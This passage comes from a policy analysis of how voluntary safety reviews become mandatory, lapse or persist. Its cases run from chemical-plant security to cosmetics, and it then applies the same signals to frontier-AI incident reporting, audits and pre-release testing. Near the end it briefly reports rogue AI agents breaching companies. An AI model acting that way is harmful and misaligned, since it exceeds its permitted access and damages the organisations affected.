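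The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) records Paul's reasons. He said the Senate had held no hearings on whether the programme worked, that owners and insurers already had good reason to protect a plant, and that the cost of compliance kept small firms out of the industry. He also said the programme duplicated the work of other agencies. Paul offered to let the extension pass if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require every new bill to be checked for overlap with existing programmes. Peters refused because other committees had concerns about that bill. The authority expired at the end of the following day, 27 July.

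Paul was partly right about duplication. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) cites a GAO review that found six of eight other federal programmes had some requirements that overlapped with CFATS. The review also found possible gaps, because the law excluded certain sites.

Large companies such as Dow and BASF wanted the programme renewed. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official quoted by HSToday, said the industry "loves this regulation" because the standards never rose and fines were rare. But the trade groups that supported renewal also represented small companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.

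### What stopped, and what continued voluntarily

CISA cancelled its inspections immediately. Murray (2023), the official in charge of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the agency had been inspecting about 160 sites a month and finding security gaps at more than a third of them. At those rates, it would have done about 6,400 more inspections by December 2026 and found gaps in more than 2,100.

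The watchlist checks also stopped. CISA had been checking about 9,000 new names a month. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000 checked. At that rate, the roughly 360,000 names it would have checked since the lapse would have included about nine matches. A match means that the government suspects a link to terrorism, which doesn't prove that the person planned an attack. But company representatives told GAO that losing these checks was their most serious problem.

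CISA continued to offer voluntary help through ChemLock, which it had started as a pilot in 2021 and which provides free advice, training and site assessments. About 100 inspectors moved to ChemLock after the lapse, though Murray called it "in no way a replacement" for the compulsory programme. ChemLock then shrank as well, as the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency stopped most on-site assessments.

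Congress had not restored CFATS by September 2026. GAO recommended that CISA at least offer watchlist checks to companies that wanted them. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the idea, citing legal, privacy and resource problems, although the compulsory checks had cost only about $500,000 a year.

Paul predicted in 2023 that "nobody will notice" the lapse, because companies would not tear down their fences. The prediction is difficult to test. By June 2026 CISA had not assessed the lapse's effect on security, and it no longer had the information to identify high-risk sites. Even a long period without an attack would be weak evidence, because such attacks are rare.

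### The information-sharing law

Paul also held up renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law supports companies that voluntarily tell the government and each other about signs of cyberattacks, such as a malicious website, but officials do not review products. It offers the kind of safe harbour that many voluntary reviews lack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the law protects companies from antitrust and other liability for sharing, and exempts what they share from public disclosure laws.

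The cyber threat-sharing law's original authority ended on 30 September 2025. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the law lapsed from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and again from 31 January to 3 February 2026. Congress ended each lapse with a short extension attached to a spending bill. The February extension was retroactive to the original expiry date, according to Wiley Connect. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, but industry groups want renewal until 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

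Companies could still share information during the gaps, but Mayer Brown (2025) advised that new exchanges would lack the law's protection. Most seem to have kept sharing. About a month into the first gap, a CISA official said sharing was "holding steady" (The Record, *Cyber info sharing ‘holding steady’ despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says*, 2025). A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such data, had not seen much change, but he said the uncertainty might have discouraged new participants (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Firms may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to restore the protection, so the episode does not show what a permanent lapse would do.

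A mandatory counterpart has made less progress. In 2022 Congress ordered CISA to require operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents and ransom payments. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, sent it to the White House for review a year later, and was still waiting for that review to finish in late November 2026.

### Whether compulsory reviews last longer

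Making a review compulsory does not ensure that it lasts. CFATS ran for 16 years and Biden's AI reporting requirement for less than 15 months, while Britain's voluntary pesticide scheme lasted 29 years and voluntary cosmetics registration in the United States lasted 50. These cases are too few to establish an average, but they show that the legal basis matters at least as much as compulsion. Medicines licensing and the new cosmetics rules rest on statutes that need no periodic renewal.

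An expiry date puts even a popular programme at risk. If each renewal has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the chance of passing five in a row is 59 per cent. CFATS was renewed four times, but the fifth renewal failed even though almost the whole House supported it. Close to a deadline, one senator can demand a concession on an unrelated subject, as Paul did both times. For a fast-changing technology such as AI, a scheduled reconsideration may still be useful, because Congress might otherwise leave outdated tests in force for years.

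The two lapses also suggest that voluntary arrangements decline more gradually than mandatory ones. Inspectors immediately lost their right to enter chemical plants, whereas companies that had shared information for a decade could continue to do so. An agency replacing a voluntary review with a compulsory one might therefore do well to keep the voluntary channel open.

### What an agency needs before it can compel

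An American agency can make a request binding only if a statute gives it the power to do so, and it usually has to consult the public first. If it skips the consultation and issues guidance that it treats as binding, a court can set the guidance aside. The Administrative Procedure Act makes exceptions to the consultation requirement for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs functions, among others.

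Courts have also become less willing to read broad powers into old statutes. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Supreme Court applied this doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it held that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not allow the EPA's plan to move electricity generation away from coal.

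*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended forty years of judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, and it affects smaller claims of agency authority too. In that case, herring boat owners challenged a requirement to pay for the observers the government placed on board, which the fisheries statute did not expressly authorise for their boats. An agency that used a general statute to make AI developers pay for outside auditors could face a similar challenge.

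Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court recognized that words such as "appropriate" may do so. TSA's legal position is fairly secure because its 2007 statute tells it to issue pipeline security regulations if it considers them appropriate. An agency with a vaguer statute has an incentive to ask for little, as the FDA did in its proposed rule on food ingredients.

### Requests that sound like orders

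Officials can still make informal requests despite these limits. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, courts can generally review only "final agency action", and a phone call usually does not qualify. The Constitution limits officials' use of pressure, but mainly where speech is involved.

A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book, but it reminded distributors that it could recommend prosecution, and police officers visited them to ask what they had done about the lists. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributors had been legally free to ignore the lists.

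*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) confirmed that principle. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to be lenient about unrelated violations by insurers at Lloyd's if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and urge others to avoid it, but they may not use threats to punish or suppress its views. Judges distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

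By those tests, the White House task force's October 2026 statement to AI companies looks coercive, since the task force called incident reporting "not optional" and said failures would not be tolerated. But *Vullo* concerned the suppression of opinions, whereas officials asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 because of what it could do to computer systems. The courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. The precedent would apply much more directly if officials threatened a developer over its model's political answers.

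Paul objects to the information-sharing law because of the same concern. His amendment would make it illegal for officials to pressure social media companies to restrict speech. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a case about such pressure because the plaintiffs could not show that it was likely to cause them future harm.

### The argument for governing by threat

*Agency Threats* (Wu, 2011) defends the use of threats in industries that are changing quickly, though most lawyers regard them as a way of avoiding proper procedure. These threats are warning letters, speeches and private meetings in which officials tell firms how to behave and hint at what may follow. A rule for a new technology might last for decades even though the agency understood little when it wrote it. If the agency ignores the industry instead, the public has no influence while the industry is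 taking shape. Threats let officials act early and change course easily. Wu accepts that they are much harder to justify once an industry has settled down.

Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replies that an agency can also investigate, hold workshops, publish a notice of inquiry or use the emergency procedure for rules. An agency that knows too little to write a rule may also know too little to tell firms what to do. Threats can cost as much as rules, and they give officials power without predictable procedures.

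Wu and Brito disagree about one of Wu's examples. In 2004 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission announced four "Internet Freedoms" that he expected companies to respect. The next year the commission investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to settle without admitting wrongdoing. Wu considers this a useful threat. Brito points out that when Comcast, a far larger company, challenged the commission over similar principles, a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the commission had no authority to enforce them.

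TSA's pipeline directives support Brito's argument because they show that a fast procedure can also produce written orders with expiry dates. But TSA had that procedure only because Congress created it. No agency has a general power to order safety tests of AI models, and more fact-finding would not give one that power. Wu's argument is therefore stronger for AI than for most industries, at least until Congress acts.

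A threat is also less dangerous if the recipient can challenge it in court, as Comcast did. An AI developer that refuses a request may instead face an export control order that takes effect immediately, with little prospect of ordinary court review. Its compliance is therefore very weak evidence that the request was reasonable.

### The powers available for AI

The Defense Production Act, which Biden used to require reports on large AI models, is a reasonable basis for collecting results that a company already has. Using it to make a company run new tests, or to stop a release, would require a much broader reading of the Act and invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine. A permanent reporting rule would also take time. The Commerce Department proposed one in September 2024 and had not finished it when Trump revoked Biden's order. Most of the Act, including the power to collect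 information, expires unless Congress renews it, though the power to block foreign takeovers is permanent.

The government can act fastest through export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions from public comment and ordinary court review, and officials can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. This is why the Commerce Department could act so quickly against Anthropic in June 2026. But the law covers exports and access by foreign nationals, so it cannot directly prevent sales to Americans. Although Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, a developer that could might keep serving American customers under the same order.

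Procurement needs the least new authority, because the government can set conditions on what it buys. An agency could refuse to buy any model that CAISI had not tested, and developers that wanted government work would have to submit their models for testing. But in 2021 and 2022 several courts blocked a vaccination requirement for federal contractors, partly because the procurement statute did not clearly authorize it. Each new president can also change such conditions, as presidents did with the orders on union notices for contractors. A developer that sells nothing to the government, including one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, can ignore these conditions.

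## Signals that came before each outcome

An agency's legal powers affect how it can make a review compulsory but do not explain when it will, since TSA and the EPA both left theirs unused for years. Eight signals might help predict whether a voluntary programme will become mandatory, stay voluntary or lapse, though none fits every case.

| Programme | Years voluntary | Participation | Existing authority | Trigger event | Industry position | Outcome |
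|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British medicines | 7 | High among trade association members | None | Thalidomide, before the review began | Preferred voluntary review | Mandatory |
| British pesticides | 29 | High among members, but some imports bypassed it | None | European objections to a private boycott | Wanted a law by 1964 | Mandatory |
| Foreign investment (US) | 30 | Unknown | Could block or undo a takeover | None | No clear common position | Mandatory for some deals |
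| Engineered plants (US) | 34 so far | Nearly complete | Could act against unapproved additives | None | Largely accepted a mandate in 2001 | Voluntary |
| GRAS notices (US) | 28 so far | About 40 per cent | Disputed power to require notices | Tara flour illnesses, then Kennedy's direction | Divided | Voluntary, with a rule proposed |
| Cosmetics registration (US) | 50 | 40 per cent or lower | None | Hair loss complaints and asbestos in make-up | Large companies in favour | Mandatory |
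| Cryptography papers (US) | From 1981, with no clear end | Disputed | Export controls, open to challenge | None | Researchers opposed compulsion | Lapsed |
| Nanomaterials (US) | 2 | About 10 per cent of materials | Could demand reports | None | Opposed the rule | Narrower mandate in 2017 |
| Nanomaterials (Britain) | 2 | 13 submissions at most | None used | None | Mostly did not respond | Lapsed |
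| Pipeline security (US) | 18 | Nearly complete | Could issue orders immediately | Colonial attack | Preferred voluntary review | Mandatory |
| Vehicle self-assessments (US) | 10 so far | At most a quarter of developers in 2019 | Could demand information | None, despite a death in Tempe | Wanted exemptions in return | Voluntary, with crash reports mandatory |

### Signals of a coming mandate

Visible disasters preceded three of the six mandates: medicines, cosmetics and pipelines. Pesticides, foreign investment and American nanomaterials became subject to compulsory rules without one. Engineered plants, cryptography and British nanomaterials had no disaster and no mandate, which fits the pattern. The other two cases fit it badly because people were harmed but no mandate followed. The FDA proposed its GRAS rule four years after the tara flour illnesses, and the death in Tempe strengthened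 opposition to a bill that would have made self-assessments compulsory. A disaster seems to lead to a mandate quickly when officials already have measures to impose, as TSA did for pipelines.

An industry can also respond to a disaster by regulating itself. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical manufacturers set up Responsible Care, a code of conduct for their trade association's members. Favourable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 per cent to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one firm harmed other chemical firms more after a major crisis, and less once the industry had created an institution to regulate itself. Careful firms therefore have a reason to act after a rival's accident, but they may prefer their own code to a statute.

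Undercutting by firms outside the voluntary programme was clearly a signal of a coming mandate only for pesticides. Even there, manufacturers had complained about cheap uncleared imports for two decades before Parliament acted. British drug companies faced some competition from outsiders, but ministers already intended to legislate. The other four mandates came without much undercutting on price, although scandals at some cosmetics firms damaged the others. A company can rely on a rival's GRAS letter without paying for it, yet this has not led to a mandate in 28 years. The four remaining programmes had no prominent complaints of undercutting and did not become mandatory, as the signal predicts.

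Large firms asked for a common rule before the mandates on pesticides and cosmetics. Drug companies and pipeline operators preferred voluntary review but got a mandate anyway, as did the nanomaterials companies that had opposed one. Biotechnology companies largely accepted compulsory notification in 2001, but it was never imposed. Some food manufacturers support the FRESH Act, which has not passed, and the vehicle industry's 2017 bargain also failed. Cryptography and British nanomaterials are the only cases in which industry did not ask for a mandate and none followed. Investors had no clear common position. Industry support probably helps a bill most when legislators can agree on what firms will receive in return.

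Mandates in other jurisdictions had their clearest effect on cosmetics, where companies wanted relief from differing state rules and already met stricter ones in Europe. State laws have created similar pressure over GRAS notices, although the prospect of a federal rule also helped to stop a New York bill. California, Canada and France acted on nanomaterials years before the EPA finished its rule, but Britain set up no register despite the French example. California's vehicle permits did not lead to a federal equivalent. Foreign approval rules helped the voluntary system for engineered plants survive, because developers had already assembled the data those rules required. Mandates in other jurisdictions played no evident part in the remaining cases, all of which became mandatory except cryptography.

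### Signals that a programme will stay voluntary

A call-in power predicts participation better than it predicts how long a programme will last. It helps to explain why so many foreign investors filed voluntarily for thirty years, and why most still do. The FDA's power over unapproved additives has a similar effect on developers of engineered plants. The British medicines programme, both nanomaterials programmes and the cryptography review had no such power and soon ended or faded. But the pesticide and cosmetics programmes stayed voluntary for decades without one, and vehicle self-assessments have lasted ten years. GRAS notices are hard to classify, because the FDA can act against an unsafe ingredient but often does not know that it exists. Pipeline operators agreed to reviews although TSA hardly ever threatened to use its power over them.

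Benefits to participants helped sustain the reviews of foreign investment, engineered plants and pesticides. The cryptography and nanomaterials programmes offered participants almost nothing and did not last. GRAS letters help companies sell ingredients, but participation is still low. British drug companies gained little from review except a delay in legislation, which lasted only seven years. Cosmetics registration is the main exception, since it lasted fifty years despite offering few benefits. Pipeline reviews and vehicle self-assessments have also lasted without large rewards. All three programmes asked little of companies, so they met little opposition.

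Voluntary programmes with generous benefits can still attract few firms. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of research on environmental programmes, describes a "participation paradox" in which governments attach demanding entry conditions to the best rewards, so few firms apply. The EPA's Performance Track offered some relief from regulation and had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that could have joined.

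### Signals of a lapse

A shortage of staff at the regulator was not a reliable sign that a voluntary programme would lapse. TSA and CFIUS both had serious staff shortages, but their programmes became partly or wholly mandatory. The FDA is short of food reviewers and has proposed to require more notices. Nothing suggests that a shortage of reviewers ended the cryptography or nanomaterials programmes, and staffing does not clearly explain the outcomes of the other five.

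A regulator's small size seems to affect the form a mandate takes more than whether one is adopted. TSA let third parties do the annual design reviews, Congress gave investors a five-page form, and the FDA would let companies sell an ingredient while it reviews the notice.

A fading threat of legislation could explain why voluntary review lapsed in cryptography, where researchers had less to fear once government lawyers had doubted that compulsory review was constitutional. But developers of engineered plants kept consulting the FDA after the 2001 rule stalled, British pesticide manufacturers kept notifying the government of their products after ministers dropped the 1972 bill, and vehicle developers kept publishing self-assessments after the 2017 bill failed. Both nanomaterials programmes ended while officials were still considering compulsory requirements. In the other five cases, the threat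 did not clearly fade before the outcome.

### Whether voluntary programmes change behaviour

The fading-threat signal's weak record is surprising, because Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary environmental programmes work best when mandatory regulation is a real possibility. They discuss the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 per cent by 1992 and 50 per cent by 1995. The agency had already announced plans to regulate most of these chemicals, so companies could join and make cuts they expected to have to make anyway.

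It is hard to tell how much the programme itself achieved. Khanna and Damon estimated that participation reduced releases by about 28 per cent over three years, but Vidovic and Khanna found that most of the reductions came before the programme began. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared after excluding two ozone-depleting substances that an international treaty required firms to phase out. A 2007 review in the magazine Resources put the effects of voluntary programmes at between zero and 28 per cent, and those of energy programmes at no more than 10 per cent.

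Responsible Care was industry self-regulation, with no government review, and it did not require members to get outside certification until 2005. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the estimated norm for its size and type.

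Firms with worse emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members by this measure. But when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That estimate depends mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore had good grounds for reporting no benefit, but weaker evidence that membership did harm.

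The problem is self-selection. Firms that choose to join differ from those that do not. Suppose firms with old, dirty plants join, and the programme raises their annual emissions cuts from the 2 per cent they would have managed alone to 3 per cent. If other firms cut theirs by 5 per cent, a simple comparison makes a useful programme look harmful. Now suppose the keenest firms join instead, and they would have cut emissions by 8 per cent anyway. The programme changes nothing but appears to add 3 percentage points to their cuts.

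Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to remove this bias in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for factors that made a company more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant they were measuring. For instance, pressure on a company's plant in New Jersey might lead it to join without changing what its Louisiana plant emitted. The method can fail if companies share cleaner technology between their plants.

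They found that members' plants emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and measured pollution relative to the number of employees. It found no reduction on average, and only some of its estimates showed increases, of 7 to 9 per cent. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

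The same programme may have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Members may have taken more care to prevent accidents than pollution because an explosion damages the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people.

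Responsible Care began requiring third-party certification in 2005, which let researchers test whether outside checks reduced emissions and accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared changes in emissions at members' plants with those at other plants, 821 in all, and found no discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents. Accidents are rare, so the second study could have missed a modest improvement.

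Reviews that combine many programmes have found mixed results. *Assessing the Performance of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (Darnall and Sides, 2008) pooled several earlier studies and found that, overall, participants did not improve more than non-participants. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (Flankova, Tashman and colleagues, 2024) combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found better environmental results where a programme's internal rules were more rigorous. Pooled results can still be biased by self-selection in the original studies. *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* argues that such problems have generally led evaluators to overstate what voluntary programmes achieve.

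All these studies measure environmental performance or accidents, not whether a programme survives. A programme's results can be a poor guide to its survival; the cosmetics register, for example, lasted a long time despite little use.

### Limits of the comparison

Eleven cases are too few to test eight signals properly. If each signal is either present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, so some combination will seem to explain almost any outcome. The cases are also not fully independent, because the FDA ran three of the programmes and the two nanomaterials schemes had much the same purpose.

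The choice of cases also affects the result, because most have a well-documented outcome. Programmes that officials quietly stopped running leave fewer records, so lapses are probably more common than the two in eleven found here.

Hindsight makes some signals look clearer than they were. If the British pesticides bill had passed before the 1970 election, the manufacturers' 1964 request would now look like a strong signal instead of a weak one. An observer in 1972 had little reason to expect that a dispute over European competition rules would decide the matter twelve years later.

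### The signals for frontier AI in December 2026

Incident reporting, outside audits and testing before release could have different outcomes because different signals are present for each. The table covers prospects for a US federal mandate.

| Signal | Incident reports | Outside audits | Government tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Disputed: real incidents, little known harm | Disputed, for the same reason | Disputed: Mythos caused alarm more than known damage |
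| Undercutting by non-participants | Absent | Absent so far | Disputed: a delayed launch can cost sales |
| Large firms want a common rule | Disputed: mostly general calls for legislation | Present in Amodei's plan | Present in Amodei's plan, but with no agreed design |
| Local or foreign mandates | Present | Present, with Illinois audits due from 2028 | Absent, though the EU can evaluate models |
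| Call-in power | Absent | Absent | Disputed: export controls can stop access but not order a test |
| Private benefits | Absent | Disputed | Present: skilled help with security |
| Regulator too small | Absent, since few firms would report | Present, which favours private auditors | Disputed |
| Fading threat | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The threat of legislation has grown since the November elections. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that any commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. A stronger threat could therefore make firms more willing to accept review but more reluctant to make specific written promises.

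Whether AI has had its trigger event depends on how much harm one thinks such an event requires. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House completed its testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. The framework remained voluntary despite those breaches. The September accord also followed a hack involving AI models, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No AI incident has yet affected ordinary people as widely as thalidomide or the Colonial shutdown did.

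Of the three, incident reporting is probably the closest to becoming a federal mandate. California already requires it, New York will from January, and the administration has called it "not optional". As with NHTSA's crash reports, companies would find the requirement awkward to oppose in public. But NHTSA had a clear power to demand information, and the White House task force has not identified a similar power, so a lasting mandate may need a statute.

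The companies in the September accord should have some experience with audits by the time Illinois requires them in 2028, which would make a federal requirement easier to accept. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding, though it had not done so by early December. Congress could also favour audits because private firms would do much of the work.

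Compulsory audits may still change little. Certification had no detectable effect on Responsible Care, and each AI company in the accord chooses and pays its own auditor. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet feasible. They want auditors to examine a whole company, including its security and internal use of models, and to have access to confidential information. They also recommend a body to oversee the auditors. None of the accord's known terms creates one, so the first audits could differ greatly in what they examine.

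Testing before release is the hardest to predict. Conditions favour continued voluntary testing, because developers gain something from CAISI's tests, no state requires the tests, and the voluntary agreements have already lasted through one change of administration. But officials have shown that they can stop a release. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If delays like the one for GPT-5.6 become common, developers that agree to wait could lose business to those that do not, and might then ask for a rule that binds every developer, as British pesticide manufacturers did in their industry.

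A serious attack using a model that no official had tested could lead to mandatory testing much sooner. Officials already have test methods for cyber risks, much as the TSA had security measures ready in 2021, but they would still need the power to order the tests. Without such an attack, testing could remain legally voluntary for years.
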